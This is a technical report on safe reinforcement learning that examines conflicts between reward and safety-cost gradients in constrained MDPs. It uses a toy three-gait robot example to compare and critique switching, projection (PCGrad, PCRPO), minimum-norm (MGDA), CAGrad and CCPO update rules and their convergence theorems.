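# Resolving conflicts between reward and safety-cost gradients in safe reinforcement learning

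## Reward and cost gradients, and what it means for them to conflict

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation) to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which the agent incurs whenever it does something its designers consider dangerous, and limits the average cost. Training then has two goals, and a policy change that helps one often harms the other. The simplest remedy is to work on one goal at a time. A newer family of methods measures how much the two goals conflict at the current policy and computes a single update that accounts for both.

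### The constrained problem and a running case

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function r, a cost function c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less, and a cost limit b. A policy with parameters θ, which in practice are the weights of a neural network, has an expected reward and an expected cost:

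J_r(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The task is to maximize J_r while keeping J_c(θ) ≤ b. The constraint residual, J_c(θ) − b, is positive when the policy's average cost is above the limit and negative when it is below. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed it. Typical limits are well above zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as an example from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks.

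Speed makes a convenient running case. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on simulated robots whose reward depends on how fast they run, and which incur a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed threshold. A toy version, with invented numbers, is small enough to work out by hand. The robot has three gaits:

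| Gait | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise (just under the speed limit) | 3 | 0 |
| Sprint (over the speed limit) | 5 | 1 |

The robot faces the same choice at every step, so discounting only rescales the totals, and per-step averages are enough. If the cost limit is 0.25 per step, the best policy never crawls, sprints a quarter of the time and cruises the rest, for an average reward of 3.5. The policy has three parameters, one score per gait. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so raising one score makes that gait more likely and the others less likely.

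### The two gradients and the conflict test

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. For the expected reward, the policy gradient theorem gives

∇J_r(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_r(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the advantage A_r(s, a) is the amount by which that action beats the policy's own average in that state. The expectation runs over the states that the policy visits and the actions that it takes there. In words: make better-than-average actions more likely, in proportion to how much better they are. Putting the cost advantage A_c in place of A_r gives the gradient of the cost.

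In this report, g_r is the gradient of the reward and g_c is *minus* the gradient of the cost, so g_r points towards higher reward and g_c towards lower cost. Sign conventions differ between papers. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines g_c to point towards higher cost, so we reverse the sign of g_c when presenting its results below.

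Now take a small step of length α along some direction d. Differentiability gives

J_r(θ + αd) − J_r(θ) = α (g_r · d) + o(α)

J_c(θ + αd) − J_c(θ) = −α (g_c · d) + o(α)

where o(α) stands for terms that become negligible as the step shrinks. So a short enough step raises reward if g_r · d > 0 and lowers cost if g_c · d > 0. Setting d = g_r shows what happens to cost when training follows reward alone: the cost changes by about −α (g_c · g_r), and it rises whenever that inner product is negative. The same holds the other way round, since a step along g_c then lowers reward. This is gradient conflict, and the cosine of the angle φ between the two gradients measures it:

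cos φ = (g_r · g_c) / (|g_r| |g_c|)

A negative cosine, or equivalently an angle above 90 degrees, means conflict.

In the toy case, each gait's entry in g_r is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the robot initially chooses each gait a third of the time, then g_r = (−8/9, 1/9, 7/9) and g_c = (1/9, 1/9, −2/9), in the order crawl, cruise, sprint. The cosine of the angle between them is about −0.80, so the angle is about 143 degrees. Following g_r makes the robot sprint more and raises the cost, while following g_c makes it crawl more and lowers the reward.

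A step in the direction (−1, 2, −1), which shifts weight from crawling and sprinting towards cruising, still helps both goals, because its inner product with each gradient is 1/3. In general, when the angle φ is below 180 degrees, the directions that improve both goals form a wedge with an opening of 180 − φ degrees, here about 37. Conflict therefore means that the steepest route to either goal sets back the other. It does not imply that the goals are locally incompatible, which happens only when φ is exactly 180 degrees and the wedge closes.

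Nor do reward and cost have to conflict. Safety-MuJoCo, the benchmark that Gu and colleagues built, charges a robot for poor "health" as well as for speed, for instance for falling over. A robot that learns to stay upright presumably covers more ground and pays less, and to that extent its gradients agree. (In practice an algorithm estimates both gradients from a limited batch of trajectories, so the angle it measures carries noise.)

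### Switching, and why it can oscillate

*CRPO* (constraint-rectified policy optimisation; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) proposed the switching rule that most later work uses for comparison. In each iteration, the algorithm estimates the cost of the current policy. If the estimate is at most b + η, where b is the cost limit and η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower cost. The steps can use any standard policy-optimisation method, and the rule does not depend on the angle between the gradients.

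The main alternative, the Lagrangian or primal–dual approach, performs gradient ascent on the single function J_r − λ(J_c − b) while adjusting the penalty weight λ. It raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit b and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. The weight tends to lag behind the cost. Xu and colleagues point out that it can keep suppressing cost well after the policy has met the limit, and *CSPO* (2026) illustrates how such updates may overshoot and oscillate.

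CRPO has no weight that needs time to adjust, but it also oscillates. Suppose the toy robot starts at its best policy, with a cost of 0.25, a tolerance of 0.02 and a step length of 1. The cost is within tolerance, so the algorithm takes a reward step, which raises the cost to 0.41. Two cost steps lower it to 0.30 and then 0.22. The next reward step raises it to 0.36, and the following values are 0.26, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.23. Every step undoes part of an earlier one. Gu and colleagues give the same oscillation near the threshold as the reason for their method, PCRPO, which softens the switch between reward and cost steps.

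The size of the swings depends on the step size. With steps a tenth as long, the toy robot's cost stays between about 0.26 and 0.29. It hovers around b + η rather than b because the rule keeps taking reward steps until the cost has passed the tolerance. In a sense, switching already blends the two gradients, though crudely and over time. Near the toy optimum, g_r is twice as long as g_c and points the opposite way, so the algorithm needs roughly two cost steps to cancel each reward step. The steps almost cancel on average, so the policy stays near the optimum.

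How much this matters in real training is less settled than the later papers suggest. In *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) counted CRPO's updates on one task, in which a simulated humanoid learns to stand up. They found 178 reward updates and 322 cost updates, and take this as a sign that CRPO struggles with the constraint. They may be right, but the totals don't show the order of the updates. One long opening stretch of cost reduction could give the same count as constant switching between reward and cost updates. The toy robot also needs a majority of cost steps just to stay at its optimum.

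Xu and colleagues report that on two small control tasks, CRPO's cost tracked the limit "almost exactly", while a primal–dual baseline over- or under-enforced the constraint. But their curves average ten runs, and averaging would smooth out oscillations that are out of phase between runs.

Their convergence theorem does not settle the matter either. In its simplest form it covers problems with finitely many states and actions, softmax policies, and natural-gradient steps, whose length is measured by the change in the policy's behaviour rather than in its parameters. After T iterations, a policy drawn at random from the iterates that were within tolerance has a shortfall in reward and an excess over the cost limit that are both of order 1/√T. This guarantee does not cover the last iterate, which a practitioner would normally keep and which might come at any point in a swing.

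Wagner and colleagues separately object that cost-only steps can limit the reward an agent reaches. In their small example, the cost limit is zero and the agent can earn reward by entering a second state and behaving safely there, but at first it sometimes behaves unsafely in that state. The quickest way to cut cost is to stop entering the state. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that switches to reducing cost alone whenever it can't meet the limit, therefore never raises the probability of entering, so the initial probability caps its reward. CRPO's cost steps also ignore reward, so it plausibly has the same problem, although the proof concerns an idealised CPO update.

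Switching is still used. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a selector that updates the actor on the reward or the constraint value, one at a time.

### Complete conflict at the optimum

It is tempting to treat conflict as a fault in the training process that a good algorithm should remove. The first-order conditions for a constrained optimum show why that is only half right. Under mild regularity conditions, chiefly that g_c is not zero, any local optimum of the CMDP satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a single constraint these require the policy to meet the limit and some number λ ≥ 0 to exist such that

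g_r + λ g_c = 0 and λ (J_c − b) = 0

If the constraint is inactive, λ and g_r are both zero, so the angle between the gradients is undefined. If the constraint is active and λ is positive, then g_r = −λ g_c, so the two gradients point in opposite directions and the cosine of the angle between them is −1.

If the angle at the limit were any smaller, a small step in some direction would raise reward while lowering cost, so the policy could not be optimal.

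The multiplier λ is the rate at which reward would rise as the cost limit is relaxed. At an optimum it equals −(g_r · g_c)/|g_c|², so the gradients determine this rate as well as whether reward and cost conflict. At the toy optimum, the entries for cruise and sprint are (−0.375, 0.375) in g_r and (0.1875, −0.1875) in g_c, which gives λ = 2. (Strictly, this is the limit as the probability of crawling approaches zero, since softmax probabilities never reach zero.) Relaxing the cost limit by one unit would therefore add two units of reward, which is what the robot gains by sprinting instead of cruising.

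Successful training on a problem with an active constraint should thus drive the cosine towards −1, so an angle that widens late in a run may be a sign of convergence. Gu and colleagues say that PCRPO optimises reward and safety while minimising the deviation between the two gradients. This is a reasonable description of how to choose a step, but it can't be right as a description of the policy to aim for when the constraint is active, because the deviation is largest at the optimum. Their convergence guarantee covers angles from 0 degrees up to, but excluding, 180, so it leaves out the angle at the optimum, which is the case of most interest. That may be harmless for a method that only approaches the optimum.

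Fan and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method, with exact gradients, can converge only to a policy whose cost equals the limit and whose reward and cost gradients lie along a single line. If that policy is also a local maximum among the policies within the limit, then g_r = −λ g_c with λ ≥ 0, as the KKT conditions require.

### Pareto-stationary points and the cost limit

Complete conflict is necessary at such an optimum, but not sufficient. In multi-objective optimisation, a policy is Pareto-stationary if no small step improves both goals to first order. Equivalently, there are non-negative weights w_r and w_c that sum to 1 such that w_r g_r + w_c g_c = 0. *ParetoM³* (2026) states the condition in this weighted-sum form, and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a version based on directions that harm no objective.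 When both gradients are non-zero, the condition holds exactly when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

A problem usually has many such points. In the toy case every mixture of cruising and sprinting qualifies, since g_r = −2 g_c holds along the whole range:

| Share of sprinting | Average reward | Average cost | Constraint residual | Angle | Step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 180° | along g_r |
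| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 180° | none |
| 0.60 | 4.2 | 0.60 | +0.35 | 180° | along g_c |

The solution of the CMDP is the one Pareto-stationary point that matches the cost limit. The first policy in the table leaves part of the cost budget unused and the third exceeds the limit, but the angle between the gradients is the same for all three, so an algorithm that used only the angle could not distinguish them. Fan and colleagues criticize gradient-manipulation methods in general because two policies with similar gradient directions can have very different amounts of slack.

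Many of these methods come from multi-task learning and multi-objective optimisation. PCGrad is a multi-task method that, according to *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), removes gradient components that oppose other objectives. MGDA, a multi-objective method, searches for the weights directly. In those fields no limit singles out one trade-off, so any row of the table would be an acceptable place to stop. Safe reinforcement learning has a cost limit, so the algorithm needs the constraint residual as well as the angle between the gradients.

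The same example shows the problem with fixing the weights in advance, an approach called scalarisation. With a fixed penalty λ on cost, a robot that sprints a share p of the time and otherwise cruises scores 3 + (2 − λ)p. The best policy is to sprint all the time if λ is below 2 and never to sprint if λ is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture scores the same. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the best share within the cost limit, which is a quarter. Real problems are seldom perfectly linear in the policies that training reaches, but the example suggests why a Lagrangian method has to keep adjusting its weight, and why a small error in the weight can change the policy a lot.

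### When the optimum uses the whole cost budget

The argument so far has assumed that the constraint is active at the optimum, and Fan and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, suppose that at least one policy meets the cost limit, but that no policy which maximises reward without regard to cost does. Then every constrained optimum has J_c = b exactly. In the running example, if running at full speed exceeds the speed budget, the best policy within the budget uses all of it.

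The proof uses occupancy measures instead of parameters. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The proof relies on expected reward and expected cost both being linear in the occupancy measure, since each is a sum of per-step amounts weighted by time spent. It also relies on the set of possible occupancy measures being convex, which means that a weighted average of any two is the occupancy measure of some policy.

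Suppose, for contradiction, that some constrained optimum costs less than b. Compare it with a policy that maximises reward regardless of cost. By assumption that second policy costs more than b. It must also earn strictly more reward than the supposed optimum, because otherwise the supposed optimum would itself be an unconstrained maximiser within the limit, and there are none. Now mix the two occupancy measures, with a small weight m on the second. By linearity the reward of the mixture is strictly higher than that of the supposed optimum. Its cost rises too, but stays within the limit for every m up to

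(b − cost of the supposed optimum) / (cost of the second policy − cost of the supposed optimum)

which is a positive number. So a better policy exists within the limit, and the supposed optimum was not one.

The toy example works the same way. A robot that sprints a tenth of the time has a cost of 0.10 and a reward of 3.2. The unconstrained maximiser always sprints, with a cost of 1 and a reward of 5. The largest weight the mixture can give the maximiser is 0.15/0.90, or one sixth, which results in a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 3.5.

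Fan and colleagues add a local version, which ties the result back to the angle. Suppose a policy has a little unused budget, and a step along −g_c uses up a fraction β of it. To first order the reward changes by

β · |J_c − b| · ( −(g_r · g_c) / |g_c|² )

This is a gain precisely when the gradients conflict. The robot that sprints a tenth of the time has 0.15 of its budget unused, and using half of that at the exchange rate of 2 increases its reward by 0.15. Without conflict, moving towards the limit gains nothing to first order, so an interior policy is not necessarily wasteful. The result also requires the unused budget to be small relative to how sharply the two functions curve.

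The main theorem has practical limits. If the robot's top speed is below the threshold, the fastest policy is also lawful, so the hypothesis fails and the constraint may well be inactive. More importantly, the theorem covers all stationary policies, which are rules that choose actions from the current state alone, and a neural network can represent only some of these. The conclusion provably carries over if the best policy within the network's class attains the same reward as the best constrained policy overall, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the toy robot had to commit to a single gait, its best lawful choice would be to cruise at zero cost, leaving the entire budget unspent. For a large network on a realistic task, the true constrained optimum is generally unknown, so practitioners have to assume that the network is expressive enough and cannot check it. Even when this condition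 holds, the theorem concerns global optima, and training may stop at a local optimum in the interior of the feasible region.

A cost limit of zero is a special case. Wagner and colleagues argue that it is the right limit wherever any violation would be a catastrophe, and that a positive limit in such settings turns the problem statement into a tuning parameter. If costs can't be negative, every policy that meets a limit of zero is exactly on the boundary, so the theorem adds no information. The cost is also at its minimum there, so for a smoothly parameterised policy g_c is zero and the angle is undefined. An angle of 180 degrees therefore can't identify a solution to a task with a zero limit. Fan and colleagues exclude the case where g_c is zero by assuming that its length stays above some positive constant.

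## Choosing a direction when the gradients conflict

When the gradients conflict, a method has to pick one direction from the wedge of directions that improve both goals. Most of the rules for picking it come from multi-task learning, in which a single neural network learns several tasks and each task supplies its own gradient. Some of their guarantees are valuable in that setting but of little use for a policy that has to meet a cost limit.

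### One weight fixes the direction

If g_r = (2, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), their inner product is −2 and the angle between them is 135 degrees. The directions that improve both goals form a 45-degree wedge strictly between (1, 1) and (0, 1).

Now consider updates of the form d = g_r + w g_c, where w is the weight on cost reduction. Their first-order effects on the two goals are

d · g_r = |g_r|² + w (g_r · g_c) = 4 − 2w

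d · g_c = (g_r · g_c) + w |g_c|² = −2 + 2w

so both are positive when w is between 1 and 2. In general, under conflict, the range is

|cos φ| · |g_r|/|g_c| < w < (1/|cos φ|) · |g_r|/|g_c|

With two gradients, every rule below produces an update of this form, up to its length. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing w and a step length, and projection is just one way to calculate w.

The lower end of the range equals −(g_r · g_c)/|g_c|², which is also the expression for the multiplier λ at a constrained optimum. The range narrows as the conflict deepens. At 135 degrees the upper end is twice the lower, at 170 degrees it is only 3% higher, and at 180 degrees the two ends meet at |g_r|/|g_c|, where the gradients cancel. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* derives an equivalent range and notes that it shifts during training, so a fixed weight can fall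 outside it. The plain average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5), has w = 1, which is exactly the lower end of the range, so it raises reward and leaves cost unchanged to first order. If g_r were any longer, the average would raise cost.

### Projecting one gradient or both

One-sided projection removes from g_r the part that points against g_c:

g_r⁺ = g_r − [(g_r · g_c)/|g_c|²] g_c = (1, 1)

The result is perpendicular to g_c, and its inner product with g_r is 2. To first order, no other direction raises reward faster for a given step length without raising cost. For the toy robot that starts by choosing each gait equally often, g_r⁺ is (−1/2, 1/2, 0), in the order crawl, cruise, sprint. A step in this direction moves weight from crawling to cruising and leaves the score for sprinting unchanged.

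Symmetric projection does the same to g_c, which gives

g_c⁺ = g_c − [(g_r · g_c)/|g_r|²] g_r = (0, 1)

and then adds or averages the two results. The average is (0.5, 1), with inner products of 1 and 0.5, so this step improves both goals. Each projected vector is perpendicular to the other original gradient, so the gain in reward comes entirely from g_r⁺ and the reduction in cost entirely from g_c⁺.

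Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced symmetric projection as PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". For each task, the algorithm goes through the other tasks in random order and removes the component of the task's gradient that opposes the other task's gradient, but only when the inner product of the two is negative. Any standard optimiser can then use the sum of the resulting gradients in place of the ordinary gradient.

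Whether symmetric projection is better than one-sided projection depends on the current cost. If the cost is above the limit, it has to fall, and a step along (1, 1) doesn't reduce it. If the cost is exactly at the limit, it doesn't need to fall further, so the symmetric step gives up reward unnecessarily. For steps of length 1, g_r⁺ raises reward by about 1.41, while the symmetric average raises it by only 0.89. This question doesn't arise in multi-task learning, because every task's loss should fall.

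### What PCGrad's theorems cover

Yu and colleagues hypothesize that conflicting gradients cause trouble when they also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and the curvature makes the linear approximation overstate the gain on the dominant task and understate the damage to the other. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because the plain sum of the gradients is already the right direction if the aim is to lower the summed loss of all tasks and the steps are short enough.

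Their first theorem concerns two convex losses. If the gradient of the summed loss changes at a rate of at most L, and the step size t is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to a minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. In the proof, each step taken under conflict lowers the summed loss by at least

(t/2) · sin²φ · |g_1 + g_2|²

where g_1 and g_2 are the gradients of the two losses. This amount vanishes at 180 degrees, which is why the algorithm can get stuck there. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since noise in the estimated gradients makes an angle of exactly 180 degrees improbable. For a CMDP with an active constraint that is less reassuring, because the solution itself is at 180 degrees, and so are many policies that are not solutions.

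The second theorem is the one that is meant to show an advantage over the plain sum. It drops convexity and states when a single PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than a plain step of the same size would. It has three conditions:

cos φ ≤ −2|g_1||g_2| / (|g_1|² + |g_2|²)

ℓ ≥ ξL

t ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL)

Here ℓ is a lower bound on the average curvature along the plain step, and ξ is sin²φ · |g_1 − g_2|²/|g_1 + g_2|². The first condition requires the gradients to conflict strongly or have very unequal lengths, the second requires high curvature, and the third requires a long step.

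The running example fails the first two conditions. The first requires a cosine below −0.94, and the example's is −0.71. The second fails because ξ is 2.5 and ℓ can't exceed L.

The third condition seems to me more telling than its authors suggest, so it is worth a short calculation. Since ξL is not negative, t must be at least 2/ℓ. For a plain step, the curvature bound implies that the summed loss changes by at least (ℓt²/2 − t)|g_1 + g_2|², which is zero or positive for any such t. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a plain step that is already too long to reduce the summed loss, and it does not guarantee that the PCGrad step reduces it either. Shortening the step would be another remedy. The two theorems also never apply to the same step, since one needs t to be at most 1/L and the other at least 2/L. (The conditions are sufficient and not necessary, so PCGrad may well help in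 other cases.)

### The minimum-norm direction and CAGrad

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012 and Sener and Koltun applied to multi-task learning in 2018, finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. It chooses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise |w_r g_r + w_c g_c|. If the minimum is zero, the policy is Pareto-stationary and the algorithm stops. Otherwise the shortest average points in a direction that improves every goal. Equivalently, among directions of the same length, MGDA takes the one whose smallest inner product with any of the gradients is largest.

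For two gradients there is a closed form. Draw the line segment between the tips of g_r and g_c; the update is the point on it nearest to the origin. Under conflict that point is always in the interior of the segment, with

w_r = (|g_c|² − g_r · g_c) / |g_r − g_c|²

In the example, w_r is 4/10, and the update is 0.4 · (2, 0) + 0.6 · (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6). Its inner products with g_r and g_c are both 0.4. Whenever the gradients conflict, both inner products equal the squared length of the update.

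Whether equal gains are fair depends on the units of reward, which are usually arbitrary. Suppose a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, so that g_r becomes (20, 0). Equal gains now require a direction almost perpendicular to g_r, and the angle between the MGDA update and g_r increases from 72 to 87 degrees. The angle for symmetric projection instead falls from 63 to 48 degrees. Both updates remain inside the wedge, which still runs from 45 to 90 degrees. The angle for the plain average falls to 3 degrees, which is outside the wedge, so that update raises cost.

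Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* that MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so the starting parameters largely determine which trade-off the user gets. In their toy problem with two losses and two parameters, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto set but stopped at different points on it.

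Their alternative, CAGrad, keeps the update close to the average gradient g_0 and, within that limit, maximises the smaller of the two gains:

maximise min(d · g_r, d · g_c) subject to |d − g_0| ≤ c|g_0|

The constant c, chosen in advance, sets how far the update may stray from the average. The solution has the form

d = g_0 + c|g_0| · g_w/|g_w|

where g_w is the weighted average of g_r and g_c that minimises g_w · g_0 + c|g_0||g_w|. The algorithm only has to search over the weights, of which there are as many as there are tasks, and not over the millions of parameters in d.

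In the example, g_0 is (0.5, 0.5). For c up to 0.5, the best correction points along g_c, and the update's inner products with g_r and g_c are 1 − c and c. At c = 0.5, the update is (0.25, 0.75) and both inner products are 0.5. From there on, the update points in the same direction as MGDA's, and increasing c only lengthens it. However, CAGrad doesn't guarantee that both goals improve. If g_r were twice as long, the step would raise cost for any c below about 0.45.

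What CAGrad does guarantee is progress on the average. If c is below 1, the gradients are smooth and the step size is small enough, each step lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to (1 − c²)|g_0|², so the algorithm converges to stationary points of the average loss. (Liu and colleagues speak of a minimum, but the theorem covers stationary points.)

CAGrad keeps moving towards the optimum of the average objective, which is useful in multi-task learning but a drawback in a CMDP. With equal weights, the average objective is J_r − J_c up to scale, with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost. At that penalty, the toy robot's best policy is to sprint all the time. MGDA and PCGrad would stop at the first mixture of cruising and sprinting they reached, while CAGrad would continue from there towards constant sprinting. Liu and colleagues note that g_0 could instead be the gradient of another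 user-specified objective. In safe reinforcement learning, the natural candidate would be a Lagrangian with an adjustable multiplier, though their theorem assumes a fixed objective.

### CCPO and the safety cone

Cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), the method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning*, starts from the same two projected gradients as PCGrad. All their combinations with non-negative weights form what the paper calls the safety cone, which is the wedge together with its edges. CCPO requires both weights to be strictly positive, so that the update makes an acute angle with g_r and with g_c, and sets them in inverse proportion to the lengths of the original gradients:

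d = (|g_c| g_r⁺ + |g_r| g_c⁺) / (|g_r| + |g_c|)

In the example this gives about (0.41, 1.00), with inner products of 0.83 and 0.59.

The weighting makes the two projected contributions equally long, so the update bisects the wedge. The same direction can be had without any projection. Substituting the formulas for g_r⁺ and g_c⁺ gives

d = (1 − cos φ) · |g_r||g_c|/(|g_r| + |g_c|) · ( g_r/|g_r| + g_c/|g_c| )

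so CCPO scales both gradients to length 1 and adds them, and the projections affect only the length of the step. This also explains why multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect on its direction, which stays at 67.5 degrees to g_r in the example.

| Rule | Update d | d · g_r | d · g_c | Weight w on g_c per unit of g_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Project g_r only | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
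| Project g_c only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Symmetric projection, averaged (PCGrad) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| CCPO | (0.41, 1) | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Minimum norm (MGDA) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The inner products depend on the length of d as well as its direction, so a larger entry is not necessarily better. The last column is easier to compare. The four rules that improve both goals here give weights between 1.33 and 1.5, a narrow range compared with the effect of changing the reward units.

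In CCPO, g_c is the gradient of a learned risk measure between 0 and 1, called the constraint aggregation function, rather than of the expected cost J_c. This function adds up discounted violations along a trajectory and gives later ones less weight if the trajectory has already been unsafe. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no violation signal and a deterministic policy, it equals γ^N, where N is the time of the first violation. The geometry is the same whichever quantity is used to compute g_c.

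### How long the step can be

A direction inside the wedge guarantees joint improvement only for a sufficiently short step. CCPO's main theorem gives a usable bound. Suppose that the gradient of the reward objective changes at a rate of at most L_r, and that of the risk at a rate of at most L_c. Then for a step of size η along d,

change in reward ≥ η (g_r · d) − (L_r/2) η²|d|²

and the right-hand side is positive if η is below 2(g_r · d)/(L_r|d|²). The inner product g_r · d is proportional to sin²φ for CCPO's update. So is the paper's upper bound on |d|², and the two factors cancel. What remains is

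2(g_r · d)/(L_r|d|²) ≥ (|g_r| + |g_c|)/(2 L_r |g_c|) > 1/(2L_r)

The calculation for risk is the same with the roles reversed. Any η below both 1/(2L_r) and 1/(2L_c) therefore raises reward and lowers risk if the angle between the gradients is less than 180 degrees, even when their magnitudes are very different.

Equal weights do not give this result. For the symmetric average, the same calculation gives a bound of 4|g_r|²/(L_r|g_r − g_c|²), which can be very small when g_r is much shorter than g_c. With g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−9, 4.36), the bound is 0.034/L_r, compared with at least 0.55/L_r for CCPO, which is a reason to prefer CCPO's weights to PCGrad's.

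When the gradients conflict, MGDA's direction d has an inner product of |d|² with each gradient, so its step-size bounds are 2/L_r and 2/L_c. Like CCPO's bounds, these do not depend on the angle between the gradients or on their lengths, so this property is not a reason to prefer CCPO over MGDA. The substantive difference between the two rules is that MGDA's direction depends on units and CCPO's does not.

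The theorem assumes exact gradients and smooth objectives on a compact set of parameters that every update stays inside. The constants L_r and L_c are usually unknown for a neural-network policy. In practice, CCPO estimates both gradients from samples and may take several clipped updates on the same batch, so the theorem is more a motivation for the algorithm than a guarantee about any particular training run. The paper also assumes that the sampled directions approach the true ones as estimation errors vanish, but this doesn't cover what happens when the errors remain.

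A second theorem covers CCPO over many steps. It adds the assumption that the length of g_c is at least some constant times the gap between the current risk and the lowest achievable risk. With a small enough constant step size, the policy then comes within a chosen tolerance of the minimum risk after finitely many steps and stays there. At some later step, |g_r + μg_c| is also below a second tolerance for some μ ≥ 0.

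CCPO has no cost limit b and drives risk towards its minimum, whereas a CMDP with a positive limit permits some cost. If the toy robot used its ordinary cost as the risk, CCPO would make it give up sprinting almost entirely and earn a reward of about 3, although the limit of 0.25 allows 3.5. That suits tasks in which any violation is unacceptable, but in other tasks it gives up reward that the limit would allow.

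### Progress near 180 degrees

For the averaged symmetric projection, the inner products are

d · g_r = ½|g_r|² sin²φ

d · g_c = ½|g_c|² sin²φ

The factor sin²φ falls from 1 at 90 degrees to 0.5 at 135, 0.25 at 150 and 0.03 at 170. At 180 degrees both projected gradients are zero, so the update vanishes. CCPO's inner products contain the same factor, as do MGDA's, which equal |g_r|²|g_c|² sin²φ/|g_r − g_c|².

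Part of this slowdown comes from how the formulas set the length of d, and an algorithm that rescales every update to a fixed length can remove that part. Near 180 degrees, symmetric projection then makes progress roughly in proportion to sin φ instead of sin²φ. The rest is unavoidable, because no rule can improve both goals quickly as φ approaches 180 degrees. The unit direction that best balances the two goals makes an angle of φ/2 with each gradient, so its progress on either goal is cos(φ/2) times what that goal's gradient alone would achieve. This factor is 0.38 at 135 degrees and 0.09 at 170.

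In multi-task learning, the slowdown is a nuisance at worst, since a vanishing update means that no further joint improvement is possible. But in safe reinforcement learning, the update can vanish while the policy is still far from its cost limit, as it does when the toy robot sprints 60% of the time. Symmetric projection and MGDA both return a zero update there, so another rule is needed. CCPO follows g_c alone once sin φ falls below a preset threshold, while PCRPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, follows a single gradient once the cost is far enough from the limit.

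### Two claims in the PCRPO paper

When PCRPO combines the gradients, it uses symmetric projection if they conflict and the plain average otherwise. Neither of the two arguments Gu and colleagues give for this rule is sound.

They first argue that under conflict, the projected average is at least as long as the plain average, and conclude that projection handles the conflict better. Their reasoning is that the projected sum equals the plain sum plus a positive multiple of each gradient. That is correct, but the gradients point in partly opposite directions, so the additions can shorten the sum. The ratio of the squared lengths is

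|g_r⁺ + g_c⁺|² / |g_r + g_c|² = sin²φ · |g_r − g_c|²/|g_r + g_c|²

If the gradients are equally long, this simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which is above 1 when they conflict, so the claim holds. It can fail when their lengths differ. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−9, 4.36), the projected sum has a length of about 4.76 and the plain sum about 9.11.

A longer vector is no better, because the step size can scale either vector to any length and PCRPO limits how far each update may change the policy's behaviour. In that example, the plain sum is longer but has an inner product of −8 with g_r, so it lowers reward, while the shorter vector has an inner product of 0.19 and slightly raises it.

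The ratio above also equals ξ in PCGrad's second theorem, which requires ξ to be below 1. The theorem can therefore support projection over the plain sum only when the projected vector is shorter, which is the opposite of what Gu and colleagues claim. In the counterexample, ξ is about 0.27, so the theorem supports projection there if the curvature is high and the step is long enough.

Their second argument is that PCRPO improves on gradient surgery (PCGrad). They represent PCGrad's update as (g_r + g_c⁺)/2, with only the cost gradient projected, and observe that it can still conflict with g_c. They are right about this formula, since in the running example it gives (1, 0.5), whose inner product with g_c is −0.5.

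This differs from PCGrad as Yu and colleagues define it. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other, and the convergence proof in their paper uses an update with both corrections. The full listing that Liu and colleagues reproduce stores the projected gradients separately and always projects against the originals. With two gradients, the result is g_r⁺ + g_c⁺ or their average, which is PCRPO's own rule up to a factor of two. At angles below 90 degrees, PCGrad combines the gradients unchanged, exactly as PCRPO does, although Gu and colleagues write that gradient surgery does not consider such angles.

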